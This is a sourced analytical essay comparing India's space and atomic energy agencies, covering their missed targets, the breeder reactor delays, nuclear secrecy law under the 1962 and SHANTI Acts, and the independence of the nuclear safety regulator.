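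ISRO misses its own deadlines too. In August 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised that Indian astronauts would fly on an Indian rocket by 2022. Eight years later the programme, Gaganyaan, had yet to make its first uncrewed orbital flight. Shrivastav (2026), in *ISRO's High-Stakes Comeback*, lists that flight among seven launches that ISRO planned by March 2027. A few months earlier, the Department of Space's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) had listed thirteen launches of ISRO's rockets for the same financial year, with four Gaganyaan missions counted separately. Lele (2026), in *ISRO's comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05*, counts two launch attempts by early September 2026, against 60 by China and ten by Russia in about the same period. Lele thinks ISRO had no good reason to stop flying its other rockets while it investigated the PSLV.

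ISRO's next missions may also slip. It plans to launch two more Moon missions and a Venus orbiter between October 2027 and September 2028, according to Rediff's *India's Space Plans Hit Funding Snag* (2026). The Wire's *Parliamentary panel flags space technology transfer at disproportionately low prices* reports that a parliamentary committee has warned that slow spending puts those dates at risk.

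### Heavy-water reactors and missing megawatts

Most Indian reactors run on natural uranium and use heavy water, which is water whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, to keep the chain reaction going. The operator therefore avoids the difficult work of enriching uranium. India learned the design from Canada, which helped build the first two such reactors in Rajasthan and withdrew after India's 1974 nuclear test.

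The DAE finished the second of these reactors without Canada. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, criticizes the department's broken promises but gives it full credit for what came next. The department built largely Indian reactors at Kalpakkam and Narora, redesigned their main components, and raised output per unit from 220 megawatts (MW) to 540 and then 700. It also built plants for heavy water, enrichment and several kinds of fuel. Together with its uranium mines and its reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, these make India one of the few countries with a full fuel cycle.

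*Nuclear Power in India* (2006), a paper by the physicist M. V. Ramana, the programme's best-known critic, lists the foreign help India received before 1974. Britain supplied drawings and fuel for the first research reactor, Canada supplied the second, and American laboratories and other facilities trained 1,104 Indian scientists. The later work is no less impressive for this, but the DAE became self-reliant after twenty years of generous foreign teaching.

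The most recent success came on 30 November 2026, when the eighth unit in Rajasthan began its first chain reaction. It is India's fourth 700 MW reactor, and once it enters service the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation will have 25 working reactors with a combined capacity of 9,480 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026).

Here is how the DAE's forecasts compare with what it had built by each forecast date. The early figures come mainly from Ramana, the 2020 figure from a 2026 article by Abbas and Ramana, and the 2024 figure from Tellis.

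| Forecast made | For the year | Forecast (MW) | Installed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954, by Bhabha | 1980 | 8,000 | about 600 |
| 1962, by Bhabha | 1987 | 18,000 to 25,000 (accounts differ) | about 1,000 |
| 1969 | 2000 | 43,500 | 2,720 |
| 1984 | 2000 | 10,000 | 2,720 |
| 1990s | 2020 | 20,000 | 6,200 |
| 2018 | 2024 | 13,480 | 7,425 |

The last two installed figures are net, so they exclude the power the stations use themselves. India's gross capacity reached Bhabha's figure for 1980 in March 2024. Nuclear power supplies about 3 per cent of the country's electricity.

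Forecasts of India's nuclear capacity have become more accurate. India had 8 per cent or less of the capacity that Bhabha forecast for 1980 and 1987, about 30 per cent of the 2020 target and a little over half of the 2024 one. Part of the improvement is because the last forecast looked only six years ahead, when most of the reactors in it were already under construction. The government now wants 100,000 MW by 2047, more than ten times the present capacity. In 2026 a parliamentary committee said the expansion was falling "significantly short" of that goal, Physics World reported.

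Recent reactors have also been late and over budget. Abbas and Ramana report that the four 700 MW units were due in 2015 and 2016. The first three entered service between June 2023 and April 2025, and the fourth has just started up. The cost of the pair at Kakrapar, in Gujarat, rose from 115 billion to 225 billion rupees, and that of the Rajasthan pair from 123 billion to 229 billion.

Those increases are not unusual for the industry. Abbas and Ramana cite a study of 180 nuclear projects around the world in which 175 went over budget, by an average of 117 per cent, compared with about 96 and 86 per cent for the Indian pairs. India's delays look worse against the industry than its cost overruns do. The average project in the study took 64 per cent longer than planned, while the first Kakrapar unit took more than twice as long as planned.

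### The breeder reactor at Kalpakkam

India has little uranium and a great deal of thorium, which cannot fuel a reactor directly. In 1954 Bhabha proposed a three-stage plan to use the thorium. Heavy-water reactors would burn uranium and leave plutonium in their spent fuel. Breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they use, would then produce more plutonium and later convert thorium into a usable form of uranium. A third set of reactors would run mostly on thorium. The DAE's larger forecasts assumed dozens of breeders, so its long-term plans depended on working breeders.

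India's fast breeder programme began with a small test reactor at Kalpakkam. The Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) started work on it in 1971 and expected to commission it in 1976, but it started up only in 1985, at a fraction of its intended power. It reached its full rating of 40 megawatts of heat on 7 March 2022, according to *Major Projects and Achievements of DAE* (2025), the department's written answer to Parliament.

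The DAE first spent money on the larger machine, the 500 MW Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, in 1987–88 and hoped to have it running by 2000. Construction began in October 2004, with start-up due in 2010. In 2005 the director of the laboratory responsible said it would be ready eighteen months early. The India Forum's *Problems with the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor* (2021) collects sixteen official statements made between 2010 and 2020, most of which put completion a year or two away. In August 2014 a minister told Parliament that the project was 97.6 per cent complete.

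India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor started up on 6 April 2026. By then its estimated cost had risen from 34.9 billion to 81.8 billion rupees, an overrun of 134 per cent, according to *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) by IPFM, an international panel of experts on nuclear materials. The plant that will reprocess the reactor's fuel has slipped from 2014 to December 2029. Start-up means only that a chain reaction has begun, and a breeder needs months of tests before it can supply power. DAE officials had expected the reactor to be operational by September 2026, according to the Deccan Herald's *Fast breeder reactor to become operational by September 2026*.

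Officials have given several reasons for the delay. They first blamed the December 2004 tsunami, which struck Kalpakkam two months after construction began. The former head of the company building the reactor told Rediff's *India Nuclear Journey Takes A Hanuman Leap* (2026) that the restart required a new safety review, that the 2011 Fukushima accident led to more safety measures, and that equipment then had to be reworked. In 2025 the government cited "first of a kind technological issues", according to IPFM's *Another delay for India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor* (2025). These causes are all believable, but planners knew in 2004 that the reactor was the first of its kind, and a six-year schedule left little room for technical problems.

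### Why did the two agencies' results differ?

ISRO has done better than the DAE partly because it can afford to lose a rocket. At the prices above, the two Kakrapar reactors cost as much as 80 to 115 PSLV launches. ISRO has flown the PSLV 64 times in 33 years and could correct its design after each flight. India has 24 working power reactors, several of them imported, and Tellis points out that the DAE built its own one at a time or in very small numbers, often without a standard design. It therefore learned slowly, and its suppliers never got the savings of a long production run. ISRO also tends to be slow when it takes on something large and unfamiliar. The cryogenic engine took twenty years, and Gaganyaan is at least four years late.

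Sanctions explain less of the DAE's shortfall than its defenders suggest. They did real damage, as Tellis accepts. But in 1970, four years before the nuclear test that brought them on, Sarabhai admitted that the programme had "slipped badly in relation to targets" (quoted by RUPE, an Indian research group on political economy, in 2010). The DAE made its forecast for 2000 in 1984, after ten years under sanctions, and still reached barely a quarter of it. Other countries lifted most of the restrictions in 2008, but the Kakrapar reactors, begun in 2010, were still years late. ISRO was under sanctions too, though they came later and covered less of its work.

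Funding is harder to judge because the two sides describe different budgets. Ramana says the DAE has nearly always received what it asked for, and cites the growth of its budget from 18.4 billion rupees in 1997–98 to 55 billion in 2006–07, which more than doubled it after inflation. But the government told the Lok Sabha that, for the five-year plan that began in 1992, the DAE had proposed spending 151 billion rupees to meet its target for 2000. The government approved 43 billion, of which only 7.6 billion was to come from the budget, and the power corporation had to earn or borrow the rest.

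Tellis reconciles the two accounts. Governments paid generously for the DAE's laboratories and staff but were reluctant to pay for reactors, because nuclear electricity cost more than the alternatives. The corporation borrowed, and the interest often exceeded the cost of the components. The DAE could therefore reasonably blame a lack of money for missing the 2000 target, but not for the breeder, since the government declared in 2015 that the project had faced no financial constraints. In 2024–25 the government sanctioned 11.8 billion rupees of equity for the breeder and released 6 billion, of which the project used 5 billion, according to another reply reprinted by Aviation Defence Universe.

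ISRO's budget is smaller than the one for atomic energy, so a bigger budget doesn't explain its better record. The Ministry of Finance's *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026* (2025) show about 240 billion rupees for atomic energy after receipts, and the ministry's *Demands For Grants, 2025-2026* (2025) show 134 billion for space.

Leadership doesn't distinguish the two agencies either. Sarabhai ran both programmes until his death. Dhawan then led the space programme for twelve years, and Homi Sethna, a chemical engineer who had worked under Bhabha, led atomic energy for eleven. Both were able technical men with long tenures and access to the Prime Minister. Dhawan may well have been the better manager, but using the agencies' results as evidence would assume that management explains them.

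The DAE's weak record suggests that visible results are not enough to discipline an agency. Anybody can count reactors, and the shortfall in megawatts has been public since the 1970s. Outsiders could see each missed date for the breeder as clearly as a failed launch, but they could not judge the next promised date because only the people at Kalpakkam knew what the remaining 2.4 per cent of the work involved. Unlike a launch, a large construction project lets managers promise a new completion date every year.

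The evidence about users gives more support to the idea that they improve an agency. ISRO built satellites for government bodies including the telephone department, the weather service and the state broadcaster. Officials from these bodies sat with ISRO's on the committee that coordinated the INSAT satellites. India bought the first INSAT satellites from an American company, and ISRO's own followed in 1992. European rockets launched the heavy ones. So ISRO's customers needed a working service and could get it elsewhere.

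The DAE's customers were state electricity boards, which could buy coal power instead and so had little reason to complain when a reactor was not built. Where the DAE has direct users, its work seems to reach them. Since 2020 it has released 25 improved crop varieties for farmers, and its new cancer treatments have gone to hospitals. These are much easier to deliver than a breeder reactor, and the DAE compiled the list itself, so the comparison is only suggestive.

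The DAE also made the plutonium and did the scientific work for India's nuclear weapons, which gave it something besides electricity to offer a Prime Minister. *History of The Power of Promise*, an extract from Ramana's 2012 book, describes the tests of May 1998 as a godsend for a department under attack for its failed projections. Its budget began to climb in the same period. On this reading, successive governments got what they most wanted from the DAE, and the shortfall in electricity mattered less to them than to its critics. This explanation fits the timing of the budget increases, but it is the hardest for outsiders to test because so much of the weapons work is secret.

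### Continuity and missed targets

People who defend the agencies' autonomy point first to continuity. In a strategy paper, the Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) describes its approach as long-range planning and a high degree of self-reliance. The best evidence for this is its heavy-water reactors. The DAE started with a Canadian design in the 1960s, lost Canadian help in 1974 and had a 700 MW version running by the early 2020s. A secretary who moved on every few years would probably have dropped the programme or bought foreign reactors as soon as that became possible. Technical leadership also helped, since a scientist heading a department can tell whether a proposed design makes sense. There is less support for the claim that insulation protected the agencies' budgets, as the five-year plan of 1992 shows. The AEC's special powers let it spend the money it had, but didn't oblige the finance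 ministry to give it more.

Ramana complains that the department faced no consequences for failing. He argues that it sets unrealistic targets to stay important to politicians, as does an article in The India Forum (2019). After each failure, the department made a new promise and often received more money. In a review of his book, Prayas, an Indian energy research group, calls the nuclear establishment "memoryless". The journalist Pal Chaudhuri (2012) blames national pride, arguing that Indians stopped asking whether the programme was efficient once foreigners had put it under siege.

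The pattern is real, and most of the numbers behind it come from the government's own statements. Ramana's account of the motive is less secure, because nuclear planners were far too optimistic everywhere, and an agency can make a forecast ten times too high without being insulated. Abbas and Ramana themselves recall that in 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency thought 3,600 gigawatts the most likely world nuclear capacity for 2000, and the actual figure was about 350.

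"No price" is also too strong. The government cut the DAE's plans severely in the 1990s. In 2025 it gave the department nearly 60 billion rupees less than requested, according to LatestLY's *Parliamentary panel raises concern over lower allocation to DAE* (2025). The SHANTI Act also ended the state's control of the nuclear business by allowing private companies to own a majority stake in plants.

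Insulation is best at explaining persistence. France, Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States all tried breeder reactors, found them troublesome and expensive, and largely gave up. In India, the department that wanted the breeder also advised the Prime Minister on whether to continue, and the parliamentary committee for science was still pressing for the breeder in 2018–19. Defenders call this continuity, while critics call it a lack of consequences. If the breeder eventually gives India cheap power from thorium, the defenders will have been right to be patient, though estimates in The India Forum suggest its electricity will be much more expensive than that from heavy-water reactors.

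ISRO has been more willing than the DAE to abandon projects. It gave up the ASLV after four flights, and Jagannathan (2026), in *Why ISRO May Retire GSLV-Mk II*, reports that it may now retire the GSLV as too costly and complex. ISRO has the same reporting line as the DAE, so insulation doesn't force an agency to persist with a project. ISRO has several rockets and can give one up without ending its programme, whereas the DAE built its whole long-term plan around the breeder.

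### C-DOT and the village telephone exchange

India has had technical successes outside the Prime Minister's departments. One of the best known is the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), which the government set up in August 1984 to design a digital telephone exchange. At the time, Indians could wait years for a telephone, and most villages had none. Sam Pitroda, an Indian-born engineer who had made his money from digital switching in the United States, promised an exchange in 36 months for 360 million rupees.

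C-DOT missed its main target of building a large exchange for cities within three years. But it produced a small rural exchange that could work in heat and dust without air conditioning, and the first went into service at Kittur, in Karnataka, in 1986. C-DOT licensed its designs to many Indian manufacturers, public and private, and over the following decade such exchanges brought telephones to a great many villages.

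C-DOT had less freedom than ISRO. It was a registered society outside the civil service, so it could recruit young engineers and spend money without the usual procedures, but it had no commission with the government's financial powers, no secrecy law and no monopoly. Its main customer, the telecommunications department, already got exchanges from a state factory that made a French design under licence, so C-DOT had to produce something the department would choose to install.

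This suggests that freedom over staff and money helped Indian engineers more than the secrecy or the monopoly did. C-DOT is weaker evidence about how much the Prime Minister's backing mattered. Pitroda had the support of Indira Gandhi and then of her son and successor, Rajiv, which protected the project from a sceptical telecommunications bureaucracy. After Rajiv Gandhi lost the 1989 election, the new communications minister attacked C-DOT's record, and Pitroda soon lost his influence. C-DOT survived, but its rural exchange was already in production. A breeder reactor or a cryogenic engine would have been far from finished after five years, so C-DOT's example doesn't show whether either project would have survived the loss of its patron without a department of its own.

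## What may be kept secret about nuclear energy, and with what effects?

India's atomic energy programme has had its own secrecy law since 1948. ISRO has no such law, and C-DOT designed its telephone exchanges without one. Parliament has rewritten the atomic energy law twice, and the latest version, in the SHANTI Act of December 2025, also removes a way to obtain information that the Right to Information (RTI) Act had created twenty years earlier.

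### From the 1948 Act to section 18

The 1948 Act let the government restrict what people disclosed about atomic plants and research. Nehru told the Constituent Assembly that other countries would otherwise profit from Indian research before India did, and that countries willing to cooperate with India would stop if the results became public. Both are reasons to keep technical results secret. Whether the same power should cover accidents and faults was hardly a question in 1948, because India had no reactor.

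The Atomic Energy Act of 1962 replaced the earlier law. Section 3 allowed the Government of India to declare unpublished information "restricted" if it concerned nuclear materials, their processing, the design and operation of reactors and related plants, or research on any of these. Section 18 allowed it to restrict disclosure of anything about an existing or proposed atomic plant, including the plant's purpose, how it worked and the processes inside it. The government did not have to show that disclosure would do any harm, and the wording covered a leak in a reactor's pipes as well as the reactor's design.

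Section 18 also barred people who worked in the system from disclosing, without the government's authority, anything they had learned in their official duties, even if nobody had declared it restricted. The penalty was up to five years in prison. The section exempted information that was already lawfully public, and information about ordinary equipment that other industries also used, provided the disclosure didn't reveal the equipment's atomic use. These exemptions did not allow an engineer to report a new fault to a newspaper.

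### The 1995 safety report

In November 1995 the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), the nuclear safety regulator, completed a safety review of the DAE's installations. A. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired the board at the time, later said the review listed 134 safety issues, about 95 of them urgent. The board gave the report to the government, which classified it as secret.

The People's Union for Civil Liberties, one of India's main civil rights organisations, and the Bombay Sarvodaya Mandal, a Gandhian group, petitioned the Bombay High Court to have the report released. They also questioned how the DAE disposed of nuclear waste. The government had made an order under section 18 covering the report, and it also claimed privilege, the state's right to withhold official documents from a court when producing them would harm the public interest. The High Court rejected the petition in January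 1997, and the groups appealed to the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in January 2004, in *People's Union for Civil Liberties v. Union of India*. According to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the court said that a judge deciding a claim of privilege must ask whether the document relates to affairs of state and whether disclosure would be against the public interest. It held that section 18 was constitutional, and neither vague nor too wide, because the section limited the government's power by naming the areas in which it could forbid disclosure. The court considered the running of a nuclear plant indisputably sensitive, and thought that information about a plant's processes or technology might help a saboteur. It therefore upheld both the order and the claim of privilege, and saw no need to read the report.

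The argument about sabotage is a serious one, because a list of 134 faults in working nuclear installations would help somebody plan an attack, at least until engineers had repaired them. But by 2004 the list was eight years old. If the DAE had fixed the faults, most of the danger in publishing them had gone, and if it had not, the public had a strong interest in knowing. The court could not tell whether the faults had been fixed, because it had not looked.

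The court could have examined the material in private, as the Supreme Court did in 1981, when it read disputed government correspondence in a case about the appointment and transfer of judges and ordered its release. The reasoning on section 18 is weaker still. The section did name areas, but they covered every existing or proposed atomic plant, its purpose and everything done there. The only subjects left out were those with no connection to atomic energy.

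### Twenty years under the RTI Act

India's *Right to Information Act, 2005* is meant to reconcile open government with the need to keep sensitive information confidential. An official may refuse a request if disclosure would harm India's security or its strategic, scientific or economic interests. There is also an exemption for commercial secrets. The test is whether disclosure would cause harm, so a record is not exempt simply because it is about a reactor.

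Four other provisions applied to the DAE, which was not on the list of exempt security bodies. A public authority may release an exempt record if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. Officials can remove the sensitive part of a document and release the rest. In an appeal, the official has to justify the refusal, and the information commission can examine the document. The RTI Act also prevails over any law that conflicts with it, including, from 2005, section 18. A petitioner asking for the 1995 report under these rules would have had a much better case than the People's Union did.

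The best-known attempt to obtain nuclear records under the RTI Act concerned Kudankulam, at the southern tip of India, where the Nuclear Power Corporation was completing two Russian-designed reactors despite large protests. S. P. Udayakumar, a protest leader, asked for the plant's safety analysis and site evaluation reports. In April 2012 the Central Information Commission told the corporation to hand them over after removing the suppliers' proprietary design details. The corporation challenged the order in the Delhi High Court. The Act let an official outside the department consider a specific document and reject the department's reasons for withholding it, though it didn't make nuclear records easy to get.

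### Section 39 of the SHANTI Act

The government introduced the new law in Parliament on 15 December 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill, 2025*, and it received the President's assent on 20 December. The Ministry of Law and Justice published the *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, 2025* the next day. Section 39 covers restricted information.

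Under the Act, the "Central Government" may declare information restricted if it is not in the public domain and the government considers it detrimental to national security or the public interest. This improves on section 18 in one respect, because the government must now at least believe that the information is harmful. But the Act defines "Central Government" as the Department of Atomic Energy, so the department that runs the nuclear programme makes that judgment.

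Most of the subjects on the list come from the 1962 Act. One addition is the siting of nuclear plants, the subject people living near a proposed reactor are most likely to ask about. Another is papers that the AERB or another regulator receives in the course of its work, if the applicant has declared them strategic, sensitive or commercially confidential. The department must still make an order to restrict them, but a company has every reason to use the label freely, and the papers it sends to a safety regulator include its own analysis of what could go wrong. The Act requires the AERB to be transparent with the public, but only as far as it can be without disclosing restricted information.

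The department's widest power is to prohibit, by notification in the official gazette, publication of restricted information "or any other information" that the notification specifies. The section doesn't limit this other information to listed subjects or require any opinion about harm. Whatever the department has restricted or prohibited is then "debarred from disclosure" under the RTI Act.

| | 1962 Act, with the RTI Act from 2005 | SHANTI Act |
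|---|---|---|
| Ground for restricting information about a plant | None needed | The DAE thinks it harms national security or the public interest |
| Papers that applicants send to the regulator | Not listed separately | Can be restricted if the applicant has marked them |
| Request under the RTI Act | Officials had to show harm, and a commission could overrule them | Barred once the DAE has made an order |
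| Longest prison term for disclosing restricted information | Five years | Ten years |

Anyone aggrieved by one of the department's orders, including a refusal, may apply to a new Atomic Energy Redressal Advisory Council. Its chairman is the chairman of the AEC, who is also the DAE's secretary, and its other members are the heads of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the AERB and the Central Electricity Authority. The department's own head would therefore lead the review of its decisions, and the head of its main laboratory would take part.

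The citizen can then appeal the council's order within thirty days to the Appellate Tribunal for Electricity, an existing court-like body that will gain up to two members with nuclear expertise, and from there to the Supreme Court. The tribunal can call for the records it needs, so it could read a restricted document, which the Supreme Court declined to do in 2004. Civil courts cannot hear these matters or issue injunctions. The High Courts keep their constitutional power to review government action, because an ordinary statute can't remove it.

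But a citizen can appeal against a restriction only after finding out that it exists. A publication ban has to appear in the gazette, but the Act allows the department to declare information restricted by an order that it doesn't have to publish. Section 39 sets no expiry date for such orders and no timetable for reviewing them. The Act lists about thirty matters on which the government may make rules, and the handling of restricted information isn't among them, though a general power to make rules might cover it. The department opened draft rules for comment in August 2026. As described in World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, they are mainly about licences.

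Old orders generally remain in force as if the department had made them under the new Act. An old order under section 18, which never had to meet a test of harm, may therefore now also block an RTI request.

While the bill was still in Parliament, Manish Tewari, an opposition member, told the Lok Sabha that it gave the government "sweeping and pervasive powers". The house passed it by voice vote after the opposition walked out. Counterview's *RTI framework 'nuked'?* quotes Amrita Johri, a campaigner for the RTI Act, as saying that the government was amending that Act "through the back door" by creating new exemptions in a different law. The Indian Express (2025) objected more precisely to the "manner and finality" of the exemption in section 39, since the RTI Act already allowed officials to withhold sensitive nuclear information. In *Atomic juncture*, Das (2026) worries that the exemption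 could further limit public scrutiny of an industry with high safety and environmental stakes.

According to Counterview, the government defended the provisions as essential for national security and public safety, and said that the RTI Act already exempts sensitive information and that nuclear energy needs greater clarity. The existing exemptions weaken the claim that the provisions are essential. If the RTI Act already protected everything dangerous, the new bar affects only records that a commission would have released, either because they were harmless or because the public interest outweighed the harm.

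A better defence is that information commissioners, who are mostly not nuclear specialists, might release a document that looks harmless on its own but is revealing when combined with others. Foreign reactor companies may also refuse to send designs to a regulator if a commissioner can order their release. These are good reasons to give the commission expert advice or let it hear nuclear cases in private, but they don't explain why the department should be able to stop it from considering a case at all.

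### How secrecy delayed a usable bomb

Secrecy about nuclear work can also harm the government that keeps it, the political scientist Gaurav Kampani argued in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey* (International Security, 2014). India decided to build deliverable nuclear weapons at the end of the 1980s. Kampani examined why it had no aircraft that could reliably drop one until the mid-1990s, and why it took years more to develop the organisation and procedures for using such weapons in a war.

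He argues that Indian leaders expected the United States to punish India if it discovered the programme, so they confined knowledge of it to a very small number of scientists and officials, and told most of them only what they needed for their own task. In an ordinary weapons project, the air force would join at the start, so that engineers could design the bomb's size, weight and electrical connections to fit the aircraft. In India, work on the bomb came before work on how to carry it. Fitting it to the French-built Mirage 2000, and making sure that the pilot could release it and get away safely, took years.

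The same secrecy hindered planning. The atomic scientists kept the nuclear cores, the defence research organisation kept the rest of the bomb, and the air force had the aircraft. Bringing these together in a crisis required drills and agreed procedures, but hardly anyone in the armed forces knew enough to write them. Secrecy also worsened the principal-agent problem, because the Prime Minister could not ask an outsider about the gaps in planning without revealing secrets.

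Kampani's evidence comes largely from interviews with retired officers, officials and scientists, many of them anonymous. He also cites what followed India's open weapons tests in May 1998. With much less to hide from Washington, the government began to build a proper organisation, publishing a draft nuclear doctrine in 1999 and creating a Strategic Forces Command in 2003.

The delay has other explanations. In *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), the American scholar George Perkovich stresses how ambivalent Indian leaders were about nuclear weapons. If they never wanted an arsenal ready for use, the lack of one is no sign of failure. Their ambivalence explains rather well why India waited so long to decide to build weapons, but less well why the work went so awkwardly after the decision.

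*The Absent Dialogue* (2019), Anit Mukherjee's study of relations between soldiers and civilians in India, describes politicians, civil servants and officers failing to consult one another over conventional forces too, where there was no secret programme to protect. Nuclear planning may have suffered from the same habit, which secrecy only made worse. The timing after 1998 doesn't settle the matter either, because the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan would have made nuclear planning more urgent in any case. Officers whom the scientists had excluded also had some reason to tell an interviewer that this was a mistake.

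Secrecy was probably one of several causes, and the interviews cannot show how much it contributed. It also had little to do with section 18, which never required scientists to withhold information from the air force. Prime Ministers chose that secrecy, so a more liberal information law would not have prevented it.

### The infected computer at Kudankulam

On 28 October 2019, security researchers noticed a version of Dtrack, a program that steals data, on a public website where people upload malware for analysis. The file contained details of the Kudankulam plant's computer network. The security company Kaspersky had linked Dtrack to the Lazarus group, hackers generally thought to work for North Korea. Pukhraj Singh, a former government cyber analyst, said he had warned the authorities about an intrusion at the plant in early September.

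The next day, a plant official dismissed the reports as false information in a statement. The official said that the control systems of Indian nuclear plants were stand-alone and not connected to the internet, and that a cyberattack on them was not possible.

A day later, on 30 October, the Nuclear Power Corporation confirmed that the malware was real. India's national computer emergency team had informed it on 4 September. DAE specialists had investigated and traced the infection to a computer on the plant's internet-connected administrative network. The corporation said this network was separate from the critical internal one and that the plant's systems were unaffected.

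The first statement denied only an attack on the control systems, so it doesn't quite contradict the second. But it also called the reports false, eight weeks after the corporation had learned of the infection. The plant's official may not have known, in which case the secrecy had confused the organisation's own spokesman. If the official did know, the statement was misleading.

Outsiders can't tell whether the malware got further than the administrative network. Singh had described a more serious intrusion, and the DAE's own specialists investigated it. The corporation might well be right, but its account would be easier to believe if it had announced the infection in September or if someone outside the department had checked the findings.

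### Protecting against proliferation or protecting a reputation

Some nuclear information should stay secret in any country, because the design of a weapon, the location and quantity of plutonium, and the routines of the guards would help someone build a bomb, steal material or attack a plant. Other secrecy protects an agency from embarrassment. Since an agency can cite national security for both kinds, an outsider has to judge which kind it is by what the agency withholds and how.

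Whether secrecy is useful depends partly on who already knows. The intruder knew that Dtrack was on the Kudankulam network, but might not have realised that the corporation had noticed. The corporation therefore had a good reason to say nothing for a few days or weeks while its specialists cleaned up. After the file appeared on a public website, only Indian citizens still did not know about the intrusion.

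The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes inspection reports and notices of unusual events for commercial reactors, but withholds the details of security weaknesses. The United States has at least as much to fear from saboteurs and proliferators as India has, so when an Indian agency withholds the kind of safety finding that Americans can read online, proliferation is unlikely to be the reason. This comparison fails for installations that also serve the weapons programme. The 1995 report covered the DAE's installations generally, so parts of it may have been rightly kept secret.

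Whether an agency will release part of a document helps show why it wants secrecy. If it is guarding a technical detail, it can remove that detail and release the rest, as the information commission told the Nuclear Power Corporation to do in 2012. Publishing the number of faults in the 1995 report that engineers had since repaired would also have been of no use to a saboteur. When an agency refuses to release even a figure like that, it may be protecting its reputation, or it may just be withholding everything out of habit.

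The most revealing comparison is between what an organisation discloses about good news and about bad news of the same kind. If a power company announces how many days a reactor has run without stopping, it doesn't regard the reactor's operation as secret, so it needs some other justification for refusing to say why the reactor stopped. The DAE and its companies enthusiastically announce start-ups and records. ISRO also publicises its launches, but even without a special secrecy law to rely on, it has withheld some of its reports on rocket failures. Repealing section 39 would therefore not by itself make an agency candid.

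These tests can justify suspicion but can't prove a motive, since only someone who has read the document knows what is in it. An information commissioner could read it under the RTI Act, but under the SHANTI Act only a member of the electricity tribunal could, at the end of an appeal that starts before the DAE's own secretary.

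## Could the nuclear regulator check the department that created it?

The government's own regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), compiled the list of safety faults that the Supreme Court declined to read in 2004. The board judges the safety of reactors that the Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) builds and promotes, and for four decades its chairman answered to the DAE's secretary. This is a promoter-regulator conflict, a conflict of interest that arises when the same body advances a technology and judges its safety, because every fault it finds delays its own programme.

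### A board made by executive order

India's first two research reactors started up in 1956 and 1960 without a structured safety review during construction, according to the AERB's own history. Homi Bhabha set up a small safety committee for them in 1962, and the DAE formed a broader one in 1972. In 1979 the DAE's secretary asked a panel under V. N. Meckoni, who had sat on Bhabha's committee, to find out what was impeding the broader committee. In 1981 the panel recommended a regulatory board with its own basis in statute.

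The government took half of this advice. On 15 November 1983 it set up the AERB under a section of the 1962 Atomic Energy Act that let it delegate its powers to a subordinate authority. The board could license plants, inspect them and order them to stop, but the government could take away any of these powers with another order.

The chairman of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) reported to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), who was also secretary of the Department of Atomic Energy (DAE). The DAE handled the board's budget, staffing and parliamentary business, and wrote the safety rules that the board enforced. India Together's *India's Nuclear Prowess* points out that the heads of the Nuclear Power Corporation and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), whose plants the board inspected, sat on the AEC, while the board's chairman did not. The AEC's May 2025 membership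 list doesn't include the board's chairman either.

The board also relied on the DAE for expertise. The Standing Committee on Energy (1993) reported that BARC ran the radiation monitoring at the DAE's plants. BARC scientists sat on the board's review committees, and A. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired the AERB from 1993 to 1996, later wrote that about 95 per cent of those committees' members were on the DAE's payroll. The DAE employed nearly all of India's reactor engineers, so the board could hardly have found reviewers elsewhere. But a reviewer who went back to a DAE job after the meeting had an obvious reason not to hold up a senior colleague's reactor.

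### What Gopalakrishnan said, and how the government replied

As chairman, before he became a critic, Gopalakrishnan accused the American network CBS of having "deliberately and seriously distorted" the state of nuclear safety in India, according to Down To Earth's *Leathal laxity*. He also set up a directorate for inspection and enforcement.

Gopalakrishnan's disagreement with the DAE grew out of the 1995 safety review. Outlook's *How Safe Are Our N-Reactors* reports that the review took nine months and drew on 700 internal references. By his account, it mostly collected recommendations that safety committees in the DAE, the corporation and the board had already made and nobody had finished carrying out. He submitted it to the whole AEC and took his reports to three of its members from outside the DAE: the Prime Minister's secretary, the finance secretary and the cabinet secretary.

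In India Environment Portal's *We are confusing national pride with nuclear safety*, he says the Prime Minister's Office (PMO) could have settled the matter with a word. He guesses that it held back because the same scientists were making the bomb. He could not know its reasons, but he had taken the complaint as high as the system allowed, and nobody there overruled the department.

A second dispute concerned the reactor at Kaiga, on the west coast, where part of the inner concrete dome collapsed during construction in 1994. Gopalakrishnan promised to publish the board's report on the collapse within three months. Three years later he explained in Outlook's *'Set AERB Free'* that the AEC's chairman had told him orally not to publish it. In the same interview he praised the Department of Space as superbly managed, although its head also reports directly to the Prime Minister. So he seems not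 to have thought that this reporting line alone made an agency hide its faults.

The government answered the criticisms of Gopalakrishnan, the board's former chairman, in Parliament on 5 December 1996. The Rajya Sabha's *Safety Aspects in Atomic Energy Projects* records the exchange. Manmohan Singh, a former finance minister, asked for an independent committee of top scientists to examine the criticisms. Yoginder Alagh, a junior minister, replied that the board already had functional independence, that the government had acted on all its recommendations, and that engineers had fully carried out about twenty of them. He also complained that Gopalakrishnan had opposed India's position on the nuclear test ban treaty. Singh correctly objected that this had nothing to do with reactor safety.

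Alagh had better evidence from a parliamentary committee under Jaswant Singh, which had visited several plants and praised the DAE's commitment to safety. But when members from Karnataka, where the Kaiga plant is, asked to see the reports on its dome collapse, he refused, saying that no country publishes the structural details of its reactors. One member replied that she wanted to know what had gone wrong, not how to build a dome. Alagh then promised to give Parliament a summary. Prime Minister H. D. Deve Gowda added that two expert committees had disagreed about the cause.

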